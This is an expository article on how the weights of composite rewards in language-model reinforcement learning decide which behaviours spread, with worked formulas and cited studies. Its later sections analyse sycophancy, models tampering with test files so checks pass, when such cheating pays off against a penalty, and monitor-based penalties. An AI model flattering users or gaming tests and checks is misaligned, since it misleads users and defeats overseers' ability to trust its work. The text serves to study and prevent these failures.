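# How competing terms in a weighted reward decide which behaviours a language model learns

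## Reward terms, weights and features

A language model assigns probabilities to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next in a text, and so to whole responses. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives the model a prompt, samples some responses and scores each one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT's models in similar terms, and adds that the choice of scores and their relative weighting shape how the trained model behaves.

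The weights matter because most training runs combine several scores, perhaps one for a correct answer, one for the required layout and one for brevity. A behaviour that raises one score may lower the others by more after weighting, and training then makes it rarer.

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a rollout is a response that has been sampled from it and scored. The simplest algorithms compute the parameter change that would raise a rollout's log-probability, then multiply that change by a number representing how good the rollout was. The rollout becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the model gets no correct responses to copy, training can only strengthen behaviours that the policy already produces occasionally. It cannot strengthen a behaviour that never appears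 in a rollout, however well that behaviour would have scored.

### Where the scores come from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. The reward model then replaces the people during training. As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy.

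Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gave a fixed reward for an answer that the program could confirm as correct and nothing otherwise. This works for mathematics or for instructions that a program can check, but not for judging the quality of a letter of condolence. RLVR is attractive because a program is harder to exploit than a learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its developers used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models, where the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

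The reward terms in the same work are fairly typical. Its rule-based reward added together an accuracy term and a format term (the reasoning had to sit between set tags) at equal weight. The developers added a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because earlier training had produced a mixture of English and Chinese. This term slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people found the result easier to read. For general requests they used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference-based signal risked more reward hacking.

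Rewards for agents that use tools can include further terms. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training runs on small budgets, describes a search agent whose reward had five terms. The agent earned points for overlap with the reference answer and for grounding its answer in the retrieved passages, and lost points for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

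### The composite reward and its exchange rates

With reward terms r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the composite reward of a rollout is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

with a minus sign in front of penalties. In the standard set-up the update depends on the terms only through R. Two rollouts for the same prompt with the same R get the same push, whatever mixture of terms produced it, and this makes the weights work like prices. Suppose a rollout loses one unit of term k. To leave R where it was, term j must rise by wₖ/wⱼ units, and that ratio is the exchange rate between the two terms. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no exchange rate.

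Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0001 per token. The penalty for a thousand tokens is then 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. A thousand extra tokens of checking therefore raise the average reward only if they turn a wrong answer into a right one in more than one in ten attempts.

Some published penalties are steeper than that. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to reason for a number of tokens specified in the prompt, with targets from 100 to 4,000. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore reduced the reward by 0.3, and missing it by about 3,300 cancelled the reward for a correct answer. When the target was short, a long correct response could score below a wrong one of the right length. Aggarwal and Welleck note that a smaller penalty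 per token favours correctness and a larger one enforces the length, and that they did not tune the value extensively.

*Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026) directly tests, on a small scale, how sensitive a policy is to a per-step penalty. The policy searched a collection of images in several steps, and the reward subtracted 0, 0.02 or 0.05 for each step. If a correct answer is worth 1, the penalty cancels that reward after 50 steps at 0.02 and after 20 steps at 0.05. Both penalties shortened the rollouts. Test accuracy stayed about level with the no-penalty run at 0.02 but fell at 0.05. The smaller penalty seems to have removed steps that contributed little, while the larger one removed steps that helped find answers.

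The effect of a reward term depends on its range as well as its weight. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) sums accuracy at weight 1.0, format at 0.1 and a term for matching the distribution of human answers at 1.0. The accuracy term is −0.5 when the program cannot parse the answer and 0 when the answer is parseable but wrong. The format term also requires a parseable answer. Leaving the distribution term aside, an unparseable answer therefore scores 0.6 below a wrong answer in good format, six times the difference the format term alone would make.

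### Features

A feature is any property that a response may have or lack, such as flattery, a refusal, a second check of the arithmetic, or an unnecessary list. Reward terms affect how common features become, even though few terms are defined by a specific feature. For example, none of the formulas above has a term for a second check, but a second check adds tokens and sometimes corrects a wrong answer, so a length term and a correctness term both affect whether it becomes more common during training.

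The general question is when a feature that one reward term favours becomes more common, and when the other terms suppress it. The answer can change even if nobody alters the term that suppresses the feature. For example, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training, and later said this had helped weaken the influence of the signal that had been limiting flattery.

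Verma's search agent is an example of this failure. At step 500, it answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, responses that looked grounded had become common, with the measure of grounding near 88%, but exact answers had fallen to about 19.9%. The composite reward rose throughout, and the training score reached about 0.50. Later the run collapsed, with responses so long that they hit the length limit, and it collapsed again after Verma doubled the limit.

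Verma argues that the flaw was in the form of the reward. Every term gave reward whether or not the answer was right, so in Verma's view new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere. The repeat run rules out the length limit as the root cause. It is weaker evidence that different weights would have failed, because it did not change them. With a large enough weight on correctness, the same habits might no longer have increased the total reward.

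### From composite reward to advantage

A composite reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so training algorithms compare each rollout with a baseline. The advantage is how much better than the baseline the rollout scored, and its sign decides whether the rollout becomes more or less likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares several rollouts for the same prompt with one another:

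A = (R − m) / s

Here m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the composite rewards in the group. DeepSeekMath's developers sampled 64 rollouts per question, and DeepSeek-R1's sampled 16. Four are enough to show the arithmetic, with a correct answer worth 1 and each token costing 0.0001:

| Answer | Tokens | Composite reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.8 | +1.19 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 0.6 | +0.76 |
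| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.76 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.3 | −1.19 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the long correct rollout gets a positive advantage, though a smaller one than the short rollout gets. When the reward comes at the end of the response, as it does here, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Any padding in the 4,000-token answer therefore becomes more likely, along with the reasoning that solved the problem. Over many groups, a feature becomes more common if the rollouts that contain it score higher on average than those that don't, and less common if they score lower.

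That comparison requires rollouts that differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most rollouts in a group receive the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them were wrong. Likewise, if every rollout in a group flatters the user, or none does, the group provides no comparison between flattering and not flattering. Dividing by s can also shift how much each term counts in practice, a problem that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) examine in *GDPO*.

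### The KL penalty

Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π/π₀). Here π is the probability of a response under the policy and π₀ its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would seldom give. Training then maximises

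average R − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β stands for optimisation strength, so that a larger β lets the reward pull the policy further. Many papers, including those on GRPO, use the letter β for the coefficient itself, which reverses its meaning.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives the penalty two purposes, to preserve what the model already knew and to limit reward hacking. Limiting reward hacking matters most with a learned reward model, because a policy that maximises only the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

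The penalty discourages a rare feature from quickly becoming common. If 1% of the reference model's responses have the feature, raising that to 50% adds at least 0.5 × ln(50) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6, to the divergence. By the formula above, the penalty is roughly 0.065 of a reward unit with DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, and less than 0.002 with DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but a penalty as small as DeepSeek-R1's will do little to stop a feature that the reward terms favour by a few hundredths of a unit. DeepSeek-R1's developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could drift much further over the whole run than between replacements.

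Some large training runs now omit the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes this and calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. That seems right for badly chosen weights too. A strong penalty slows the spread of a feature that is rewarded too much, but does not change how much it is rewarded.

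### Wrong weights before language models

Problems with reward weights predate their use on language models. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how published rewards for self-driving cars score crashes. For nine of the rewards, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher score.

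They then calculated how many kilometres a car had to drive per crash to score better than it would by staying parked. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, by the paper's rough estimate, would score at least as well as a parked one (though one of the nine came from a racing game, where that standard hardly applies). All eight teams that described their design process had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until the trained car behaved acceptably. Probably none of them would have endorsed the trade-off between progress and crashes that their reward implied, and it seems that none had calculated it.

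Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt called this kind of error misweighting in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). It occurs when the proxy, the reward a designer writes down, covers the same goals as the true reward the designer has in mind but gives them different relative importance. In their example, the true reward for a traffic system combines commute time with acceleration, which stands in for carbon emissions, and the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. They distinguished misweighting from proxies that measure a goal by the wrong quantity and from proxies that measure it over too small an area.

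Across their simulated environments, more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. Misweighting did less harm than that suggests. Of the four misweighted proxies they tested, only the one that penalized lane changes too lightly lowered the true reward. Four is a small sample and none of the agents was a language model, but the result suggests that a wrong weight does harm only when the policy can reach a behaviour that the wrong weight makes worthwhile.

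## Adding up what a feature earns and costs

We can calculate which behaviours a set of reward weights makes worthwhile. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false, but their main theorem applies to any feature and any reward.

### The covariance theorem

For a single prompt, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a simple formula, with π₀ as the starting policy:

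π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(βR(y)) / Z

Here y is a response, R(y) is its composite reward, and Z is the average of exp(βR) over the starting policy's responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that π* maximises the training objective. For any policy, the objective equals (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the policy's divergence from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policy is π*.

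If one response scores one unit higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^β. With β = 1, this factor is about 2.7. With β = 25, which corresponds to DeepSeekMath's KL coefficient of 0.04, a difference of just 0.1 units gives a factor of about 12, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

Now let g be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. Shapira and colleagues' theorem is

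average g under π* − average g under π₀ = Cov(g, exp(βR)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting policy's responses, is the average of the product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when responses with the feature tend to have a higher exp(βR). The feature need not cause the higher reward, because it also becomes more common if it tends to appear in responses that score well for other reasons.

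For a yes-or-no feature the theorem takes a more convenient form. Let p be the feature's starting frequency. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βR) over the starting policy's responses that have the feature, and m₀ the average over those that lack it. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the feature, p/(1 − p), by m₁/m₀.

The theorem describes where training would end if it solved the problem exactly. Real runs usually stop short of that, but the same reasoning applies to the steps along the way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO as a selection process that moves probability from below-average responses to above-average ones, and finds that KL-regularised updates do the same when the steps are small. Shapira and colleagues also prove that as β rises gradually, the feature's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with R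 itself under the policy at that β.

### Net payoff

When β times the spread of the rewards is small, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of averages:

change in frequency ≈ β p(1 − p) × (mean R with the feature − mean R without it)

Shapira and colleagues stop at the total reward. But a composite reward is a weighted sum, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the gap splits by reward term:

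change in frequency ≈ β p(1 − p) × (w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ)

Δₖ is the mean score on term k among responses with the feature, minus the mean score among responses without it. The sum in brackets is the feature's net gain or loss in reward. Its sign determines whether the feature becomes more or less common, and one large gain can outweigh several small losses.

In an invented example, some responses open by praising the user's question, which raises their learned style score. These responses are also slightly more likely to be wrong and to break the required layout, and they run 200 tokens longer.

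| Reward term | Weight | Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.12 |
| Correctness | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Format | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Length in tokens | −0.0002 | +200 | −0.04 |
| Net payoff | | | +0.01 |

The net payoff is positive, so praise becomes more common, even though it comes with five more wrong answers per hundred. If 20% of responses start out with praise and β is 0.5, the frequency rises by about 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.0008, to roughly 20.1%.

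Suppose the designer now raises the length penalty to 0.0003 per token. The 200 tokens then lower the reward by 0.06, the net effect becomes −0.01, and at the same β the frequency of flattery falls to roughly 19.9%. Under weak pressure, the break-even penalty is about 0.00025. The designer only wanted shorter answers, but has also reduced flattery without changing the style score. A weaker length penalty, or an additional term that favours praise (as the signal from users' ratings seems to have done in GPT-4o), can just as easily make flattery more frequent.

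Each Δ should come from comparing responses to the same prompt. Suppose the policy opens with praise on most easy questions and few hard ones. If all the questions are pooled, responses with praise will look more accurate even if praise lowers accuracy on every question, because most of those responses answer easy questions. The theorem avoids this error because it applies to one prompt at a time. The overall change is the average of the changes on individual prompts, so prompts where the policy uses the feature about half the time count most.

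### Why rare features move slowly

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the policy's responses differ in the feature. It peaks at 0.25, when half the responses have the feature. At a frequency of 1% it is about 0.01, so the same net reward shifts the feature's frequency about 25 times more slowly than at 50%. At 0% or 100% it is zero, because there are no differing responses to compare. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy already sure of the right answer, whatever the user believes, has little room to become more sycophantic.

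If a feature's net effect on the reward stays constant, each training step multiplies the odds that it appears by roughly the same amount, so it takes about as long to go from 0.1% to 1% of responses as from 10% to 50%. Someone who reads a small sample of responses may miss an unwanted feature during the first stretch and be alarmed by it during the second, although its net effect on the reward was the same in both.

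Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set the starting frequency of a behaviour by hand. The behaviour was producing one particular film quotation. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce it more often and others to avoid it, then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for the complete quotation. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model:

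| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned towards the quotation | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Tuned away from it | 0.00% | 0.00% |

This fits the formula, but p(1 − p) is probably only part of the explanation. The formula assumes that the policy's averages are known exactly, but a training run estimates them from a limited number of rollouts. With groups of 16, as in DeepSeek-R1, a behaviour at 0.48% would appear in only about 7% of groups, and the other groups would give no information about it. The threshold also seems to vary. An unmodified Qwen2-7B began at 3.5%, made little progress for about 40 steps, and then reached 99.9%.

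The outcome changed when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for responses close to the quotation, and the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation almost half the time. They found a larger effect on a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised that rate to 10.2%, while partial credit for intermediate results raised it to 92.2%.

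The formula can account for this too, if each intermediate result counts as a feature. The early results are common enough to spread, and as they spread, responses that get one step further become common enough to reward. However, a copy of the model that Clay and colleagues had tuned away from the correct answer received more and more partial credit but never reached the full solution. This is a concern for composite rewards, because a behaviour that is absent at the start may still emerge if some term rewards its early stages.

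### When averages mislead

Means decide the direction only while the pressure is weak. Suppose that responses with some feature have a composite reward of 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while responses without it always have 0.5. The feature's mean reward is 0.3, so its net payoff is −0.2 and the weak-pressure formula says it will shrink. For the exact answer,

m₁ = 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(3β) and m₀ = exp(0.5β)

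and if the feature starts at 20%, the results are:

| β | m₁ | m₀ | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 19.7% |
| 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.65 | 30.6% |

At β = 0.2 the feature is less common than it was at the start, and at β = 1 it is much more common. As β increases from zero, the exponential gives more weight to the rare responses that score 3, so they make up a growing share of the responses with the feature. At about β = 0.2, the feature's mean reward reaches 0.5 and its frequency starts to recover. A policy that has found a trick that works one time in ten can behave like this, and measurements would show the trick becoming less common early on and spreading later.

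Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, where responses with the feature always get a moderate reward and a few responses without it get a very high one. The feature then becomes more common under weak pressure and less common under strong pressure. Neither reversal can happen if the composite reward takes only two values, such as 0 and 1, because the group with the higher mean then also has the higher average of exp(βR). Adding a length or style term to a correctness reward is enough to make a reversal possible.

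In the version of the praise example with the higher length penalty, praise lowered the average reward by 0.01. Suppose that 60% of responses without praise are correct and 55% of those with it, and that the other three terms together always favour praise by 0.04. Under weak pressure, praise becomes less common. Above a β of about 1.4 it becomes more common, and at β = 25 its share of responses rises from 20% to about 38%. This happens because strong pressure moves the policy towards responses that are both correct and full of praise. Once nearly every answer is correct, the two groups barely differ in correctness, but the other terms still favour praise by 0.04.

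A net payoff measured only at the start of a run can become misleading, because the losses that hold a feature back may come from a term that training is about to satisfy. It is safer to remeasure each Δ at intervals, under the current policy, and to use the weak-pressure formula only for the next stretch of training.

The split by term also fails under strong pressure. The exponential of a sum is a product, so m₁ and m₀ do not separate into one contribution per term, and they begin to depend on whether the same responses score high on several terms at once. Estimating them therefore requires the composite reward of each rollout, not just a table of average scores.

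### How often reward models favour agreement

To test whether real reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from a test set introduced with Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user questioned the model's earlier answer and asked whether it was sure.

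For each prompt, a language model generated 64 responses under a system instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct the user. Openly available reward models, trained on human preferences and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

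These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but agreement on a large minority. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and that they did not control for length or for how positive the responses sounded. Part of the gap may be a preference for an encouraging tone. The figure also covers only the direction of the gap. It comes from 64 responses of each kind, regardless of how often the policy would produce them. A policy that almost never agreed with the user on some prompt would hardly change there, even if the reward favoured agreement.

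They then tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, instead of training a policy. A larger N means stronger selection. A version of the theorem gives the exact change in frequency as N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response.

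Shapira and colleagues used responses from one model to sort the prompts by the sign of the mean gap, then sampled from a different model without telling it to agree or to correct. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. This is good evidence that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence about training, because best-of-N does not change the model. The comparison included only one trained model, tuned with Proximal Policy Optimization, and it was more sycophantic than the model it started from. That result fits the account but does not test whether the direction of the change depends on the sign of the gap.

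Shapira and colleagues trace such gaps to the preferences of the people who compare responses. If the reward model can reproduce those preferences exactly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the correcting ones 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win about 54% of comparisons overall, but their mean reward is about 0.09 lower, because the reward model must give that tenth very low scores to match their near-certain losses.

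### The same rule in training runs

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested a closely related formula during GRPO training. They started from the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes between generations. Applied to a feature of the response, the equation sets the change in the feature's average frequency after an update equal to the covariance between the feature and ω, the factor by which the update multiplied each response's probability. If ω is exp(βR)/Z, the equation becomes Shapira and colleagues' theorem.

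In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time, depending on the run. In a later test, all the suggestions were wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of them. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10 or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the answers.

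None of the reward terms depended directly on agreement. In the runs with more reliable suggestions, agreeing responses were correct more often, and that was enough to make agreement's net effect on reward positive. Agreement spread because it accompanied correct answers.

The formula accounted for the measured changes to within 0.033 on average, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion. But Soubki and colleagues calculated ω from the policy before and after each update, so the formula explained changes that had already happened and, as they acknowledge, does not forecast a run.

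Their other experiment comes closer to predicting what a model will learn. They tracked 15 signals inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on arithmetic word problems, and chose the signals by how they correlated with reward before training began. Signals with a positive correlation generally rose, those with a negative one generally fell, and those near zero mostly stayed near where they started. The signals levelled off after three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The starting correlation therefore predicted the direction of a signal's movement fairly well, but its size poorly.

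Something similar seems to hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), how often the trained model agreed with users depended on how much more often the source of the chosen responses agreed with them than the source of the rejected ones. The model can learn a property that distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones even when nobody selected the pairs for that property.

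### The smallest penalty that stops growth

If a feature would grow, the designer can subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every response that has it. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ) and leaves m₀ alone. Growth stops when the two are equal, which gives

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)

When m₁ is no larger than m₀, the feature does not grow and no penalty is needed. Under weak pressure, the required penalty λ is close to the net payoff, so the original praise example needs a penalty of about 0.01. The feature that receives a reward of 3 one time in ten needs a penalty of about 0.57 at β = 1, although a designer who compared only mean rewards would set none, because the feature's mean is below the alternative's.

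Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies in which the feature is no more common than before training, this penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise have produced. The penalty moves probability between responses with the feature and responses without it. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay as they would have been under the uncorrected reward. Raising the length penalty could also stop praise from becoming more common, but it would penalise every long response, including those that need the length.

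The penalty is guaranteed to stop the feature from growing, but it does not reduce what was already there. Using a different exact penalty for each prompt is impractical on a large scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value for all prompts. This keeps the feature level only on average, so it can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. For sycophancy, the designer also has to know which prompts contain a false belief and needs a program that detects agreement reliably. Training may then exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by favouring tacit agreement that it misses.

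They did not test the penalty in training and instead cite *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which subtracted a sycophancy score from a reward model's output. The score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. When the original reward was used to select the best of up to 32 responses, feedback on poems depended more on whether the user liked the poem. With the corrected reward, it depended less. But Papadatos and Freedman did not train a policy either, and they chose λ so that the penalty would vary about three-quarters as much as the reward. Their result supports penalising agreement in general, but it is little evidence on whether the smallest penalty would be enough.

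In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO training with a weighted reward of five terms. One term was an agreement penalty, which applied to hedged wording and to responses that implied the opinion the user was pressing. When they removed this term and retrained Llama-3.1 8B from the same checkpoint, the model scored 0.287 for this kind of agreement, compared with 0.000 under the full reward. Their other measures barely changed. The checkpoint had also scored 0.000, so the remaining four terms together probably rewarded vague agreement on balance, although none was meant to.

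This comes closest to testing such a penalty in training, and the results are encouraging. However, Mohsin and colleagues measured agreement with much the same detector that the penalty used, so some of the improvement may be responses that still agree but that the detector misses. They also set the weight by comparing training runs instead of calculating it from m₁ and m₀, so the penalty may have been much larger than necessary.

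## Comparing the feature with what the model would do instead

Whether a feature raises the reward depends on what the policy would score without it. A shortcut that scores 0.5 after its penalty lowers the reward on a prompt where the policy would otherwise give a correct answer and score 1, but raises it where the policy would otherwise fail and score 0. The same penalty can therefore be large enough to discourage the shortcut on one prompt and too small on another.

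*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that makes this comparison easy. The model gets one file with an arithmetic puzzle, where it must combine a few numbers to reach a target, and another with a short program that checks the answer. It returns both files, and can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files so that the check passes anyway. Comparing the returned files with the originals shows exactly whether the model tampered with them.

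To discourage tampering, they trained with this reward:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 |
| Passes the check only by tampering | 1 − p |
| Fails the check | 0 |

Here p is the size of the penalty, not a starting frequency as it was above.

### The break-even solve rate

Suppose the policy solves a given puzzle with probability q when it tries honestly, and that tampering always gets past the check. An honest attempt then scores q on average, tampering scores 1 − p, and the net payoff of tampering is

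(1 − p) − q

Tampering pays when q is below 1 − p.

| Penalty p | Break-even solve rate | Net payoff at q = 0.2 | Net payoff at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | +0.55 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 50% | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 25% | +0.05 | −0.35 |

This is a simple calculation, not a finding of Khalifa and colleagues, and real training departs from it in several ways.

First, the comparison assumes that the policy picks one approach at the start. A model that can check its own arithmetic may try the problem honestly and tamper only after failing. By then, not tampering is certain to earn zero, so tampering earns more reward for any p below 1. GRPO makes the same comparison within a group. If three rollouts fail and one tampers, only the tampered rollout has a positive advantage. That advantage is +1.73 whether p is 0.25 or 0.75, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which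 cancels the difference.

The calculation also holds q fixed, but training can make the responses that solve a puzzle more likely, and those score higher than tampering at any penalty. Under the exact formula for a single prompt, tampering becomes more common only if exp(β(1 − p)) is greater than q × exp(β) + 1 − q. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this holds only for β below about 2.8. At high β, training can therefore favour honest answers where the simple calculation favours tampering, provided the policy samples enough correct answers to learn from.

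One set of parameters serves every prompt, so the policy cannot have a separate tampering rate for each puzzle. Suppose it solves half the puzzles 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. With p = 0.5, tampering has the higher expected reward only on the hard half. A policy with a single tampering rate would not tamper at all, because its average solve rate of 60% exceeds 50%. With p = 0.25, it would tamper on every puzzle, including those it nearly always solves. Real policies can partly distinguish hard puzzles from easy ones, so their behaviour probably falls between having a single rate and having a separate rate for each puzzle.

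*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect with a checker that accepts the correct answer and certain wrong ones. The experiments varied how many prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the overall rate of false acceptances fixed. Accepting a wrong answer on one prompt raises its probability on every prompt, and rejecting it lowers that probability. The policy exploited the checker more when more prompts had the same accepted wrong answer, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Sharing one model across prompts helps a shortcut most when the shortcut works on every prompt, as tampering does in Countdown-Code.

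*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that learning to solve some training problems can lower a model's success rate on others. This makes a shortcut relatively more rewarding on those other problems, even though its penalty has not changed.

### What the penalties did

Khalifa and colleagues tested all three penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning had made it prone to tampering. Without a penalty, the model tampered in about 96% of its final test responses. Every penalty brought the rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model's rate of genuine solutions also recovered and kept improving. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed it, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

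The success of the smallest penalty is the hardest result to reconcile with the calculation, because a penalty of p = 0.25 should work only if the model solves more than 75% of puzzles. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered examples from the fine-tuning data in a separate run, the model ended up solving about 78%, more than in any other condition. A penalty of 0.25 may therefore have been just enough by the end of training. The remaining tampering may have been concentrated on puzzles the model could not solve, where tampering earns more reward than not tampering at any p below 1. That is a guess, but breaking down the tampering by puzzle difficulty could test it.

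The penalties also reduced test exploitation outside the puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues measured the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems that were not part of the training. As the penalty increased, this share fell from 0.38 to 0.15, and on harder LeetCode problems it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. A language model judged which solutions exploited the tests, and its agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even 0.15 is well above the model's HumanEval share before any of this training, which was 0.03.

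Khalifa and colleagues also cite a more serious kind of spread, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). By their account, Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. A break-even calculation for the coding reward would leave out that harm.

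### Penalties that depend on a detector

Comparing files catches every case of tampering with the puzzles. Most shortcuts need a fallible detector, and the expected penalty then depends on how often it notices them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a score between 0 and 1 from a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. A shortcut with the top score therefore gets 1 − λ. These are the results after 120 steps in one of their training settings:

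| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

In another setting, a weight of 2 reduced cheating from 85.1% to 2.4% of passing solutions. Jiang and colleagues point out that a detected shortcut can still outrank an honest failure when λ is 1 or less. At λ = 0.5, the break-even solve rate is at least 50%, but honest passes never rose much above 30% of attempts in any setting, so this penalty could be expected to do little, and it did almost nothing.

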